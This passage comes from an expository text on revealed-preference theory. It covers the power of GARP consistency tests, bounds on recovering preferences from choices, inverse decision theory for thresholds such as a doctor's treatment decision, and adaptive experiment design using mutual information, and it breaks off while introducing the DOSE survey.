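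One of their methods pools everyone's choices on each budget and builds artificial participants by drawing one choice at random from each pool. Suppose Ann and Ben face the two budgets above. Ann likes the second good and buys (2,4) and then (1,8), while Ben likes the first and buys (8,1) and then (4,2). Both are consistent, but an artificial participant with Ann's first choice and Ben's second has bought (2,4) and then (4,2), the contradiction from the previous section. The other three combinations are consistent, so the measured power is 25 per cent. If Ann and Ben had both bought (6,2) and then (2,6), no combination would violate GARP and the measured power would be zero. The uniform random benchmark gives 11 per cent in both cases.

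An obvious weakness of this method is that it can combine Ann's first choice with Ben's second, although they have opposite tastes and neither would be likely to make both choices. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also drew replacement choices mainly from participants who had chosen similarly on the other budgets. In the sharing experiment, 77 per cent of artificial participants violated GARP under simple pooling. When the draws came from increasingly similar people, this fell to 36 and then 15 per cent, not far above the 9 per cent of real participants who violated it. So the test would very probably catch someone who chose at random, but it could easily miss someone only slightly less consistent than the real participants.

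Their other main proposal, the Afriat Power Index, needs no artificial participants. The efficiency index measures how far budgets must shrink before all violations disappear, and the power index measures how far they must grow before one appears. Someone who buys (6,2) and (2,6) on our two budgets would have paid 14 for each bundle on the other occasion. The budgets would have to grow by 40 per cent to produce a violation, so the power index is 1.4. Someone who buys (3.5, 3.25) and (3.25, 3.5) is also consistent, but each bundle would have cost only 10.25 on the other occasion, so their power index is 1.025. This person chose bundles close to the crossing point and still avoided a contradiction, which is better evidence of consistency.

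Andreoni and colleagues suggest treating the efficiency and power indices symmetrically. A researcher who accepts an efficiency index of 0.95 as close enough to consistent should count a test as sharp if its power index is at most 1.05.

| | Sharing money | Choosing gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random choosers who violate GARP | 75% | 91% |
| Participants who violate GARP | 9% | 44% |
| Passed a sharp test, or failed only slightly | 82% | 75% |
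| Clear violation | 2% | 15% |
| Passed, but the test was not sharp | 16% | 10% |

The sharing budgets scored well because many of them crossed near the divisions that people favoured. Of the participants without violations, 71 per cent had a power index of 1, which means that even a tiny expansion of the budgets would have produced a violation. But a single pair of budgets that cross near a person's choices is enough for a good score, even if all the other budgets are useless.

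All of these measures describe power for a given set of budgets. Gauthier and colleagues ask how many randomly drawn budgets would be enough to detect a departure of a given size from utility maximisation. If a person's choices change smoothly as prices change, any rule that fits enough of those choices must be close to the person's real rule, even on budgets the person never saw. So a person whose real rule is far from every consistent rule will fail the test once they have faced enough budgets. But to calculate how many budgets are needed, the researcher must know how abruptly choices can change with prices. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to establish in practice, and present their results mainly as proof that such guarantees exist.

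### More goods, fewer contradictions

Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, with a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. Random choices therefore eventually become less likely to contradict each other, although it seems natural to expect people to contradict themselves more often when they have more goods to weigh up. In the paper's first example, which has two budgets, the share is 40/49, or about 0.82, with two goods and about 0.95 with three.

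Extending the two-budget example shows why. Suppose half of the goods cost 1 and the other half cost 2, then the prices swap, and income is 10 both times. To violate GARP, a person must spend more than two-thirds of the money on whichever goods are expensive, both times. With two goods, a random chooser does this a third of the time on each occasion. With twenty goods, a random chooser spreads the money over ten cheap goods and ten expensive ones, and the split is usually close to even.

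| Number of goods | Chance of spending over ⅔ on the expensive half | Chance of violating GARP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 4 | 26% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 14% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 0.4% |

Crawford and Tian compare this to flipping coins. Many flips usually give about half heads, because far more sequences are nearly balanced than lopsided. Similarly, there are far more ways to divide a budget nearly evenly among many goods than to concentrate it on a few.

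Their proof extends this to cycles of any length. The second bundle was affordable on the first occasion if a weighted average of price ratios is at most 1, and in that case the first purchase reveals a preference for the first bundle. Each ratio is a good's price on the first occasion divided by its price on the second, with both prices expressed as fractions of income. Each good's weight is its share of spending in the second bundle.

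Around a cycle, every good's price ends where it began, so the ratios for each good multiply to 1. But if the ratios differ between goods, the simple averages for each link multiply to more than 1. In the example, the ratios are ½ and 2 in both directions, and their average is 1.25. At least one link must therefore have a simple average above 1. For that link to hold, the person must have spent enough on the goods with low ratios to pull the weighted average down to 1. With many goods, only a tiny fraction of possible spending patterns do this.

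Let A be the area for K goods and T purchases. The theorem gives

A ≥ 1 − C e^(−cK)

where C is the number of possible cycles among the T purchases, about a million when T is 10. The constant c is positive and depends on the prices but not on K. The proof assumes that the price ratios stay within fixed limits as goods are added and that prices continue to differ enough between occasions. It is a result about the limit, so adding one particular good need not make a test weaker. The bound can also be very loose. For the example with twenty goods, it guarantees an area of only 0.13, while the true area is 0.996.

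Crawford and Tian ran simulations with price variation modelled on grocery purchases by 2,100 households in the Denver area. With 10 purchases, the area exceeds 0.9 once there are 9 goods and 0.95 once there are 11. With 20 purchases, it passes those levels at 13 and 15 goods. Even with 50 purchases, about a year of weekly shopping, the area reaches 0.95 by 20 goods, which means about 19 in 20 random shoppers would be expected to pass.

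Making prices more alike makes the test easier to fail, because the budgets then cross more often. With 25 purchases, the area reaches 0.9 at 14 goods, but halving the spread of prices raises that number to 42. But when prices hardly differ, inconsistent choices also waste little money, so a researcher who accepts an efficiency index of 0.95 may excuse many of the extra violations.

### Can a better design restore the power?

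Crawford and Tian also extended the Dutch experiment's rule for drawing budgets to more than two goods. With 25 budgets and 20 goods, the area is 0.60, so most random choosers still pass, though far fewer than with grocery-like prices, where the area is 0.99.

An experimenter might try to improve the test by basing each budget on the person's last choice. In a sequential path, which Crawford and Tian trace to Sippel, the person chooses a bundle and the experimenter sets the next budget so that this bundle is exactly affordable. Each new choice then reveals that the person likes the new bundle at least as much as the previous one. The choices contradict each other if any later bundle would have left money unspent under an earlier budget.

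In the simulations, this design did worse than simply drawing budgets at random. With 10 goods, its area was 0.97, against 0.77 for the benchmark, and with 20 goods it was 0.9996 against 0.99. The problem is that an extreme set of prices can throw the next budget far outwards or inwards, so that the budgets cross less. Crawford and Tian recommend such paths only where prices vary little or the researcher sequences the budgets carefully. (Adaptive designs that aim to estimate a preference have a different purpose, and these figures don't count against them.)

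Assumptions about preferences can restore much more power than either design. Preferences are separable if the goods fall into groups and the person's ranking within each group doesn't depend on what they have from the others. A shopper might rank combinations of fruit the same way whatever cleaning products are in the basket. Choices can then violate GARP within a group as well as overall. Under weak separability, the utilities of the groups can combine in any increasing way, and under additive separability they add up. For 24 goods and 10 purchases, Crawford and Tian found the following areas.

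| Assumption | Weak separability | Additive separability |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups of eight goods | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Six groups of four goods | 0.07 | 0.005 |

Without any grouping, the area is 0.9996. The figures for weak separability are upper bounds, because checking the full conditions would take too much computation. But failures of stricter conditions are harder to interpret. As Crawford and De Rock explain, if choices satisfy GARP but violate a stricter condition, the problem is the extra assumption, not the person's rationality. For example, the shopper may buy less fruit when the basket also contains ice cream.

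The theorem also treats every possible pattern of spending as equally likely, but some kinds of inconsistency are systematic. Someone who takes a high price as a sign of quality, and always spends everything on the expensive half of the goods, violates GARP in the example above regardless of the number of goods. A researcher who suspects a specific mistake can design budgets to catch it, even when the test has almost no power against random choice.

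### Long texts and other complicated options

Long texts differ in many respects at once, including accuracy, length, tone and caution. Crawford and Tian's theorem is about linear budgets, and texts have no prices, so any lesson about comparing texts is an inference from it. But with texts too, finding few contradictions is weak evidence of a stable preference unless the design makes contradictions possible.

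If no answer appears in more than one of a rater's comparison pairs, the choices can't form a cycle, however many pairs the rater sees. The consistency test then can't fail, because some ranking fits the choices even if the rater flipped a coin every time. When the pairs repeat answers, random choices can fail the test. A rater who flips a coin for all three possible pairs of three answers produces a cycle 25 per cent of the time. With four answers and six pairs, the figure is 62.5 per cent, and with five answers and ten pairs it is 88 per cent.

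Choices between entirely different texts can contradict one another only if we assume something about what the rater cares about. Suppose the rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, as in the simple reward model with 4,096 features described earlier. Some set of weights then fits any choices the rater makes in up to 4,096 comparisons, as long as no pair's difference in features is a combination of the other pairs' differences. With only two features, such as accuracy and length, some patterns of choices across three comparisons fit no weights. Shortening the list of features restores the test's power much as separability does, with the same drawback that a rater who seems inconsistent may just care about a feature that isn't on the list.

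## Which choices pin down a preference?

Once someone has passed a consistency test they could have failed, there is good reason to look for the preference behind their choices. In the earlier example, the person who bought (6,2) and (2,6) was consistent, but nobody could tell which bundle they liked better. More purchases narrow the possibilities. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to recover preferences from purchases without assuming a particular formula for utility, though a limited number of purchases gives only a range of possible preferences.

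### Bounding an indifference curve

Suppose a person makes these four purchases.

| Bundle bought | Prices | Income |
|---|---|---|
| A = (6, 3) | (1, 2) | 12 |
| B = (4, 4) | (1, 1) | 8 |
| C = (4.5, 4.5) | (1, 1) | 9 |
| D = (3, 9) | (3, 1) | 18 |

An observer wants to know how much of the second good would make up for having only 3 of the first good instead of 6. If that amount is y, the bundle (3, y) is exactly as good as A, so it lies on the indifference curve through A.

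The first two purchases give a lower bound on y. When the person bought A, they could have afforded (3, 4.5), so y is at least 4.5. They could also have afforded B, so A is at least as good as B. When they bought B, they could have afforded (3, 5). A is therefore at least as good as (3, 5), and y is at least 5.

The other two give an upper bound on y. The person could have afforded A when they bought C, and C when they bought D, so D is at least as good as A. Since D is (3, 9), y is at most 9.

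I took these purchases from a chooser who maximises the product of the two amounts, for whom the answer is 6.

 An observer who saw only the four purchases could say no more than that it lies between 5 and 9.

Varian's bounds also assume that preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is always at least as good as the worse of the two. The bundle halfway between C and D is (3.75, 6.75), so if this person's preferences are convex, that bundle is at least as good as A. Without the assumption, the purchases guarantee only that (3.75, 9) is at least as good as A. *Non-parametric bounds for non-convex preferences* (Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, 2017) shows that the usual bounds can lead to wrong predictions when preferences aren't convex, and proposes bounds that assume only that people prefer more to less.

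### Fitting a formula

Afriat's method of constructing a utility function needs two numbers for every purchase. Fifty choices require a hundred numbers, and it is hard to infer anything like a person's attitude to risk from them. Researchers therefore often pick a formula with a few parameters and look for the values that fit best. If the fit is poor, the person may have been inconsistent, or the researcher may have picked the wrong formula. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018) found a way to separate these two causes of poor fit in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*.

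For each purchase, researchers calculate how far the budget would have to shrink before the person could afford nothing that the researchers' formula ranks above the chosen bundle. Suppose someone with an income of 10 buys 8 units of one good and 2 of another, each priced at 1, and the formula multiplies the two amounts. The product is 16, but 4 units of each good would have given the same product for only 8. According to the formula, the person wasted 20 per cent of their money. But a single purchase can't be inconsistent, so the entire 20 per cent comes from the formula's failure to match the person's preferences.

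With many purchases, the researcher averages the waste and finds the parameters that minimize it. If the choices are inconsistent, some waste remains under any formula. Halevy and colleagues prove that this unavoidable waste equals Varian's inconsistency index, which resembles the efficiency index but shrinks each budget by its own amount. Any waste beyond that comes from the choice of formula.

They applied the method to the Berkeley experiment, in which people divided tokens between two accounts. Their formula had one parameter for how much extra weight a person gives to the better or worse of the two possible payments, and another for how quickly additional money loses its value. One participant never violated GARP, but the formula described that person's choices poorly, and even its best-fitting version implied an average waste of 13.2 per cent. It described another participant much better,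 with a waste of only 5.6 per cent, even though that person violated GARP 114 times. Inconsistency accounted for 2.9 points of that waste and the formula for the rest.

Halevy and colleagues then tested their method on new choices. At the University of British Columbia, 203 people chose from 22 budgets each. A computer immediately fitted the formula to each person's choices in two ways, once by minimising waste and once by minimising the distance between the predicted and actual bundles. It then offered the person nine pairs of options on which the two fits made opposite predictions. The waste method was right in 54 per cent of the 1,827 pairs, a small advantage over the distance method. It did better, at 62.5 per cent, among the 29 people whose fitted preferences were non-convex under both methods, meaning that they preferred some small gambles to receiving the gambles' average payoff for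 certain.

### What budgets cannot show

Choices from budgets are a poor guide to preferences of this kind. Suppose two accounts are equally likely to pay out, and x and y are the amounts in them. An averager maximises the average payment, and so x + y, while a gambler cares only about the bigger prize, max(x, y). At prices (1,2) and an income of 10, both choose (10,0), which has the largest sum and the largest single prize. Whenever the prices differ, both spend everything on the cheaper account, so no number of such budgets can distinguish them. Equal prices may not help either, because the averager is then indifferent between all points on the budget line and may pick a corner, as the gambler does.

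A single choice between (6,6) and (8,0) separates the averager from the gambler. The averager takes (6,6) because its sum is 12 rather than 8, and the gambler takes (8,0) for the prize of 8.

A choice from a budget line reveals which bundle on that line the person likes best. For the gambler, (6,6) is never the best bundle on any line, so their purchases don't reveal how they rank it against (8,0). For the same reason, purchases can never show that a person's utility isn't concave, as Afriat's theorem implies. The gambler's utility isn't concave, but the averager's concave utility fits all the gambler's purchases.

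Two choices can be enough to show that someone's preferences aren't convex. Suppose a person chooses (8,0) over (6,6) and also (0,8) over (6,6). If their preferences were convex, (4,4), which lies halfway between (8,0) and (0,8), would be at least as good as (6,6). But (6,6) has more of both goods, so their preferences can't be convex, and no concave utility function fits the two choices.

People with different preferences can make the same choices. Halevy and colleagues simulated two choosers with different indifference curves who made identical choices on all 22 budgets in the experiment. Both seemed to follow a simple rule of keeping 10 tokens safe and betting the rest on the cheaper account unless the prices were extreme. One real participant chose in a very similar way, so the same difficulty arises with people's actual choices.

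Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, gave Lloyd Shapley's example of two different preferences that lead to the same purchases. At the bundles bought, a person with either preference would trade one good for the other at the same rate, and the purchases reveal only this rate. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, point out that choices between pairs of bundles would reveal the difference. They add that Mas-Colell later proved that purchases from enough budgets do recover a preference if they don't change too abruptly with income and meet a further condition on extreme cases.

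Pairs can reveal comparisons that budget lines can't, but an experimenter may need many more of them. A choice from a pair ranks the chosen bundle against only one other, while a choice from a budget line ranks it against every other affordable bundle.

### When are enough pairs enough?

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, which Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021) developed from the earlier paper, establishes when choices from pairs are sufficient to pin down a preference. An experimenter offers a person more and more pairs and, at each stage, picks a preference that fits all the answers so far. Pairs are sufficient if the experimenter's picks must get closer to the person's real preference.

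A utility function can fit every answer a person gives and still misrepresent their preferences, even in a very simple case. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the person always prefers the larger number. The experimenter offers only numbers strictly between 0 and 1, though she eventually includes some as close to 0 as anyone could want. So far, the smallest number she has offered is 0.01. Consider a utility function that falls in a straight line from 1 at the number 0 to 0 at 0.01, then rises in a straight line back to 1 at the number 1. It increases over all the numbers she has offered, so it fits every answer, but it implies that the person likes 0 as much as 1. If she next offers 0.001, a function with its low point there fits all the answers and makes the same mistake, and no finite number of answers can rule that mistake out.

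The problem would disappear if the experimenter had answers about all the numbers between 0 and 1, because a continuous preference that ranks all of these numbers in the usual order has to put 0 at the bottom. No finite amount of data can settle where 0 ranks.

Much worse errors are possible. Chambers and colleagues prove that, whatever the person's real preference, the experimenter can choose preferences that fit all the answers at every stage but approach complete indifference between all options. This is possible because a fitted preference can swing between the options offered, and the swings get closer together as those options fill the space.

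Their main theorem rules out such errors under four conditions, along with some technical requirements on the set of options:

- The pairs cover the options densely. However small a neighbourhood one draws around a possible option, the experiment eventually uses an option inside it. It also eventually pairs every two options that it uses.
- Preferences are continuous. Someone who strictly prefers x to y also prefers anything close enough to x to anything close enough to y.
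- Preferences are locally strict. If x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y of which the first is strictly better than the second.
- The set of preferences under consideration is closed. If a sequence of preferences in the set approaches a limit, the limit is in the set too.

If the person's preference is in this set, any preferences in the set that fit the answers converge to it, no matter how the experimenter chooses among them.

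Local strictness rules out thick bands of indifference. Without it, complete indifference would again fit any answers. Chambers and colleagues prove that people with different locally strict preferences choose differently on at least one pair in such an experiment, so a wrong hypothesis about someone's preference eventually conflicts with their choices.

The example with numbers violates the fourth condition. Each misleading preference is locally strict, but they approach a limit in which 0 is as good as 1, while every number just above 0 is worse than every number near 1. This limit isn't locally strict, so the set of all locally strict preferences isn't closed.

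For bundles of goods, we can solve the problem by assuming that people prefer more of everything and that their preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity. Suppose the experimenter never offers (6,6) or (8,0), but does offer (5.9, 5.9) and (8.1, 0.1), and the person chooses (5.9, 5.9). Since (6,6) is better than (5.9, 5.9) and (8.1, 0.1) is better than (8,0), any preference that fits this choice must rank (6,6) above (8,0). The experimenter can therefore use choices between the options she offers to learn about nearby options she doesn't offer.

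Some settings have no ranking that everyone shares. For example, Chambers and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to assume that all families rank schools in the same order when school places are allocated. A theory of how people choose can sometimes take the place of a shared ranking. To pin down a person's preference over lotteries with a fixed list of prizes, it is enough to assume that the person maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all the prizes, even if nobody knows which prize is best.

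An experimenter who assumes only that people prefer more can also test a more specific theory. For example, she can recover someone's preferences about payments at different dates without assuming that the person discounts the future at a constant rate. If the estimates converge to a preference that doesn't fit constant discounting, the theory is wrong for that person. This method avoids the difficulty that Halevy and colleagues faced with formulas, but it requires far more data.

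### Choices with mistakes

If people make mistakes, there may be no preference that fits all their answers. Chambers and colleagues propose choosing the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. If one candidate contradicts 12 answers out of 100 and another contradicts 19, the experimenter chooses the first.

This estimate provably converges to the real preference if the experimenter draws the options at random from the whole space, exact ties almost never occur, and the person is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one in every pair. The chance of a mistake can otherwise vary from pair to pair in almost any way, and the experimenter doesn't need to know it. The Bradley–Terry model assumes much more, since it uses a formula to set the chance of every mistake.

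However, a person who reliably picks the worse option in certain pairs violates the last condition. For example, if most people misread one kind of lottery, the estimate of what they want will include the effect of that mistake.

### From preferences to utilities

Many utility functions represent the same preference, so an experimenter who has found the right preference may still not have a useful utility function. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that every function in a sequence can represent the right preference and the sequence can still converge to a function that represents total indifference.

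Suppose a person maximises expected utility over lotteries with three prizes, and the middle prize is exactly halfway between the other two in utility. An experimenter could assign the prizes utilities of 0.526, 0.576 and 0.626, and later change them to 0.567, 0.577 and 0.587. Both sets rank every lottery correctly, and both are standardised so that the squares of the three numbers add up to 1, apart from rounding. But if she keeps narrowing the gaps in this way, all three utilities approach 0.577, and equal utilities would mean that the person doesn't care which prize they get.

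When the prizes are money, the experimenter can solve this problem by fixing the utility of the largest payment at 1 and the smallest at 0, since everyone can agree that the largest is best and the smallest is worst. The utility of the middle prize is then 0.5 at every stage. Chambers and colleagues prove that on such a scale, utilities converge whenever preferences do, for expected utility and for many other theories of choice under uncertainty.

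Another solution is to measure a bundle by an equally good bundle that contains the same amount of every good. The person who maximises the product of two amounts finds (6,3) as good as about (4.24, 4.24), so its utility is 4.24. Differences in utility then correspond to differences in choices, which lets Chambers and colleagues calculate how quickly the estimates improve when people make mistakes. Under some further assumptions, including that utility doesn't change too steeply, the error they can guarantee for n choices among bundles of d goods shrinks in proportion to

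n^(−1/(2d))

Halving this error takes 16 times as many choices with two goods and about a million times as many with ten. These are worst-case guarantees, so an experiment may need far fewer choices, but they show that being able to recover a preference from unlimited data means little in practice. Stronger assumptions about the preference's form can reduce the number of choices needed.

### Decisions where the right answer is uncertain

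Sometimes the observer needs to learn only one number. An emergency doctor may have to decide whether to treat a patient for a suspected heart attack before knowing whether the patient is having one. The doctor can err by treating a patient who isn't or by failing to treat one who is. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study how to infer the relative weight a decision maker puts on the two kinds of error, a problem known as inverse decision theory.

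Let c measure how bad it is to treat someone who isn't having a heart attack, and 1 − c how bad it is to fail to treat someone who is. We can scale these to add up to 1 because only their ratio affects the decision. If a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, c is 0.1.

Let q be the probability of a heart attack given everything the doctor has seen. Treating the patient has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). Treatment is at least as good when

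(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c)

which simplifies to q ≥ c. The doctor therefore treats everyone whose risk is at or above the threshold c.

A doctor whose c is 0.1 and a doctor whose c is 0.3 both treat a patient with a 90 per cent risk, and neither treats a patient with a 2 per cent risk. We can tell the two doctors apart only by whether they treat patients with risks between 10 and 30 per cent.

To estimate c, the observer looks for the point where the decisions change. If a doctor treats a patient with a 22 per cent risk but not one with an 18 per cent risk, c lies between 0.18 and 0.22. The estimate is within ε of the truth once the observer has seen at least one patient within ε of the threshold on each side. Let p_c be the density of patients near the threshold, so that each patient has a chance of at least p_c ε of falling in the required range on a given side. The chance that m patients all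 miss that range is at most e^(−p_c ε m). Allowing for both sides, the observer can be sure of the estimate with probability 1 − δ after

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

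If the tests always showed for certain whether a patient was having a heart attack, q would be 0 or 1 for every patient. All doctors would then treat only the patients who were having heart attacks, whatever their c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can estimate c reliably in this case. For any method and any margin below a quarter, there is a value of c for which the estimate is wrong by at least that margin at least half the time, even with unlimited decisions. They make the same point about quarantine. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, but a decision about a traveller who has symptoms and no test result reveals how an official weighs public health against freedom of movement.

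The method can also compare how a doctor treats different groups. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for patients with and without insurance. If the doctor requires a higher risk before treating uninsured patients, the two estimates will differ. Comparing treatment rates alone could mislead because one group may have more heart attacks than the other.

### When the decision maker ignores evidence

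Real doctors don't use all the available evidence perfectly. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignores the electrocardiogram. An observer who knows this can recalculate each patient's risk from those two measurements alone, then look for the threshold as before. The formula for the number of decisions stays the same. Laidlaw and Russell's proof also covers other restrictions on the doctor's decision rules, as long as raising c only moves patients from treatment to no treatment.

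Estimating c is harder if the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor ignores. One doctor might send home a patient with a 20 per cent risk because c is 0.3. Another might have a c of 0.1 but send the same patient home because they ignore the electrocardiogram, without which the risk looks like 5 per cent. The observer then has to work out from the pattern of decisions which evidence the doctor uses. Laidlaw and Russell show that this is possible under an extra smoothness condition, but the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error can take about four times as many. They also give a case where the condition fails and c can't be identified.

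Some assumptions about mistakes are too weak to be useful. If the observer assumes only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, even unlimited data can't identify c, because doctors with slightly different thresholds could all meet that description.

These results assume that the observer knows how the evidence relates to the true risk, which Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge is rarely true in practice. The results also assume that decision makers minimise expected cost, which people may not do. For example, a doctor whose c is 0.25 but who mistakes a 20 per cent risk for 30 per cent will treat the patient, and the observer will conclude that c is at most 0.2.

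## How should the next question depend on earlier answers?

In the heart attack example, an observer needed 74 decisions to estimate a doctor's threshold to within 5 percentage points, because most patients had risks far above or below it. An experimenter who could describe hypothetical patients might need only four answers. She would first ask whether the doctor would treat someone with a 50 per cent risk. If the doctor says yes, the threshold is at most 50 per cent, so she asks about a 25 per cent risk next. Each answer halves the range in which the threshold can lie, so after four answers the range is about 6 percentage points wide.

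A single mistaken answer can ruin this method. Suppose the threshold is 30 per cent, but the doctor mistakenly says no to the first question. The experimenter then searches only above 50 per cent, and no later answer can correct the error. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* describes a similar weakness in market research, where errors propagate through questionnaires that adapt without allowing for them. A safer procedure gives every hypothesis a probability and never lowers any of them to zero. The experimenter then needs a way to compare menus by how much she is likely to learn from them.

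### What is a menu worth?

Payró and Piermont (2024), in *Modeling the Modeler*, start from the fact that each possible answer narrows down the utility functions a person might have. They propose three principles for ranking experiments:

- Information monotonicity: if one experiment always narrows the possibilities at least as far as another, it is worth at least as much.
- Structural invariance: two experiments that can narrow the possibilities in exactly the same ways are worth the same, however different they look.
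- Identification separability: the value of learning something doesn't depend on what the experimenter would have learned if the person had answered differently.

By the second principle, {(7,4), (5,5)} and {(9,3), (5,5)} are equally useful to someone considering only the selfish, total and fair hypotheses, because both pairs separate the fair chooser from the other two.

The third principle is that two designs are worth the same if they differ only in what the experimenter would have seen had the person chosen otherwise. Suppose a person chooses from four options, A, B, C and D, and the experimenter tosses a coin. In one design, heads shows her the exact choice, and tails shows her only whether it was in {A, B} or {C, D}. In another design, heads shows her the exact choice only if it was A or B, tails shows it only if it was C or D, and otherwise she sees just the pair. Whichever option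 the person chooses, both designs give her a 50 per cent chance of seeing the exact choice and a 50 per cent chance of seeing only the pair. The designs differ only in what she would have seen on the same toss if the person had chosen a different option, so they are worth the same.

Payró and Piermont prove that an experimenter follows these principles, and ranks randomised experiments by their expected value, if and only if she values each menu by a formula of this kind:

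value of a menu = the sum, over all possible answers, of μ(W) × τ(W)

Here W is the set of utility functions that would lead to a given answer, μ(W) is the probability she assigned to that set beforehand, and τ(W) is how much she values learning that the person's utility function is in W. Payró and Piermont call the total the expected identification value.

The experimenter chooses τ to suit her purpose. If she only wants to know whether someone is fair, she can set τ to 1 for answers that settle that question and 0 for the rest. If the three hypotheses are equally likely, the menu {(7,4), (5,5)} is then worth 1, as much as a menu that separates all three. If she only wants to know whether the person is selfish, the same menu is worth ⅓, because only a choice of (5,5) settles that question.

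### Measuring answers in bits

An experimenter without such a specific purpose can set τ(W) to −log₂ μ(W), so that less probable answers count for more. An answer with a probability of ½ is worth 1 bit, and one with a probability of ¼ is worth 2. The value of a menu is then the expected reduction in her uncertainty, or entropy, which equals the mutual information between the person's answer and the hypotheses. For three equally likely hypotheses and people who never make mistakes, the value is as follows.

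| Menu | What it separates | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| {(6,6), (5,5)} | Nothing | 0 bits |
| {(7,4), (5,5)} | Fair from the other two | 0.92 bits |
| {(8,1), (4,10), (6,6)} | All three | 1.58 bits |

The middle figure is an average over the two possible answers. Choosing (5,5) has probability ⅓ and gives 1.58 bits of information, while choosing (7,4) has probability ⅔ and gives 0.58 bits.

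Entropy is also highest for even splits. A pair that divides the probability in half yields 1 bit, whereas one that divides it into three quarters and one quarter yields 0.81. An experimenter might reasonably prefer the uneven pair, because it has a one in four chance of ruling out three quarters of the possibilities. Payró and Piermont therefore regard entropy as one goal that their principles permit but don't require.

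Their theory assumes that each utility function leads to a definite choice. When people make mistakes, part of the uncertainty about an answer comes from the mistakes, and mutual information leaves that part out:

mutual information = uncertainty about the answer − the average uncertainty that would remain if the true hypothesis were known

Suppose everyone picks the wrong option 10 per cent of the time. On {(7,4), (5,5)}, the chance of seeing (5,5) is then 37 per cent, so the answer carries 0.95 bits of uncertainty. Mistakes would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty even if we knew the true hypothesis. The pair therefore yields about 0.48 bits, little more than half its yield without mistakes. The yield of the menu that separates all three hypotheses falls from 1.58 bits to 1.02, if mistakes are spread evenly over the two wrong options.

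### Choosing one question at a time

An adaptive experiment repeats the same calculation after every answer:

1. Give each hypothesis a starting probability, known as the prior, and work out how likely each choice is under each hypothesis.
2. Calculate the mutual information of every available menu and offer the menu with the most.
3. Record the person's choice.
4. Multiply each hypothesis's probability by the chance it gave to that choice, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
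5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of questions or once the probabilities are concentrated enough.

Suppose the experimenter has only two kinds of pair. One kind, such as {(7,4), (5,5)}, separates the fair chooser from the others, and the other, such as {(8,1), (4,10)}, separates the selfish chooser from the others. Choosers again make mistakes 10 per cent of the time. Both kinds are equally informative at the start, and she happens to offer {(7,4), (5,5)} first.

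| First answer | Next pair separates the fair chooser | Next pair separates the selfish chooser |
|---|---|---|
| (7,4) | 0.12 bits | 0.53 bits |
| (5,5) | 0.33 bits | 0.19 bits |

If the person first chooses (7,4), the fair hypothesis falls to 5 per cent and the selfish and total hypotheses rise to 47 per cent each, so the next question should distinguish between those two. If the person then chooses (4,10), the total hypothesis rises to 82 per cent. If the person first chooses (5,5), the fair hypothesis rises to 82 per cent, and the most useful next question is a similar pair, such as {(9,3), (5,5)}, in case the first answer was a mistake.

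### Why the best questions are close calls

An experimenter learns nothing from a pair with one obviously better option, because she already knows the answer. This is a reason to ask about pairs with similar scores, even though people make more mistakes on them in the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose an experimenter wants to find out how much weight, ρ, someone puts on another person's payoff when their own is higher. Two values of ρ are equally likely, 0.2 and 0.6. The person chooses between (10,10) and one alternative.

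| Alternative to (10,10) | Chance of taking it if ρ = 0.2 | Chance of taking it if ρ = 0.6 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6,6) | 2% | 2% | 0 bits |
| (19,9) | 99.9% | 95% | 0.02 bits |
| (10.2, 9.7) | 52% | 48% | 0.002 bits |
| (14,4) | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |

Someone with a ρ of 0.4, halfway between the two candidates, would be indifferent between (10,10) and either of the last two alternatives. But (10.2, 9.7) is so similar to (10,10) that hardly anyone cares which they get, so the answer is close to a coin toss under both hypotheses. With (14,4), the experimenter can't predict the choice now, but could predict it confidently if they knew which hypothesis was true. A good question is one whose answer the experimenter can't predict from their current beliefs, and preferably one that the person finds easy to answer.

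Such questions become harder to find as the candidates get closer together. If the remaining values of ρ are 0.38 and 0.42, the pair with (14,4) yields less than 0.01 bits. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten would bring this back to 0.47 bits in this model, but the experimenter would have to pay participants more, and they might not become as reliable as the model predicts.

### Ten questions for two thousand Americans

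The largest test of this approach measured attitudes to risk and loss. In *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018) used a method they call Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE). They surveyed a sample of 2,000 people in 2015, chosen to represent U.S. adults. Each person made ten choices between a sure amount and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. To measure patience, the survey also included ten choices between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later.

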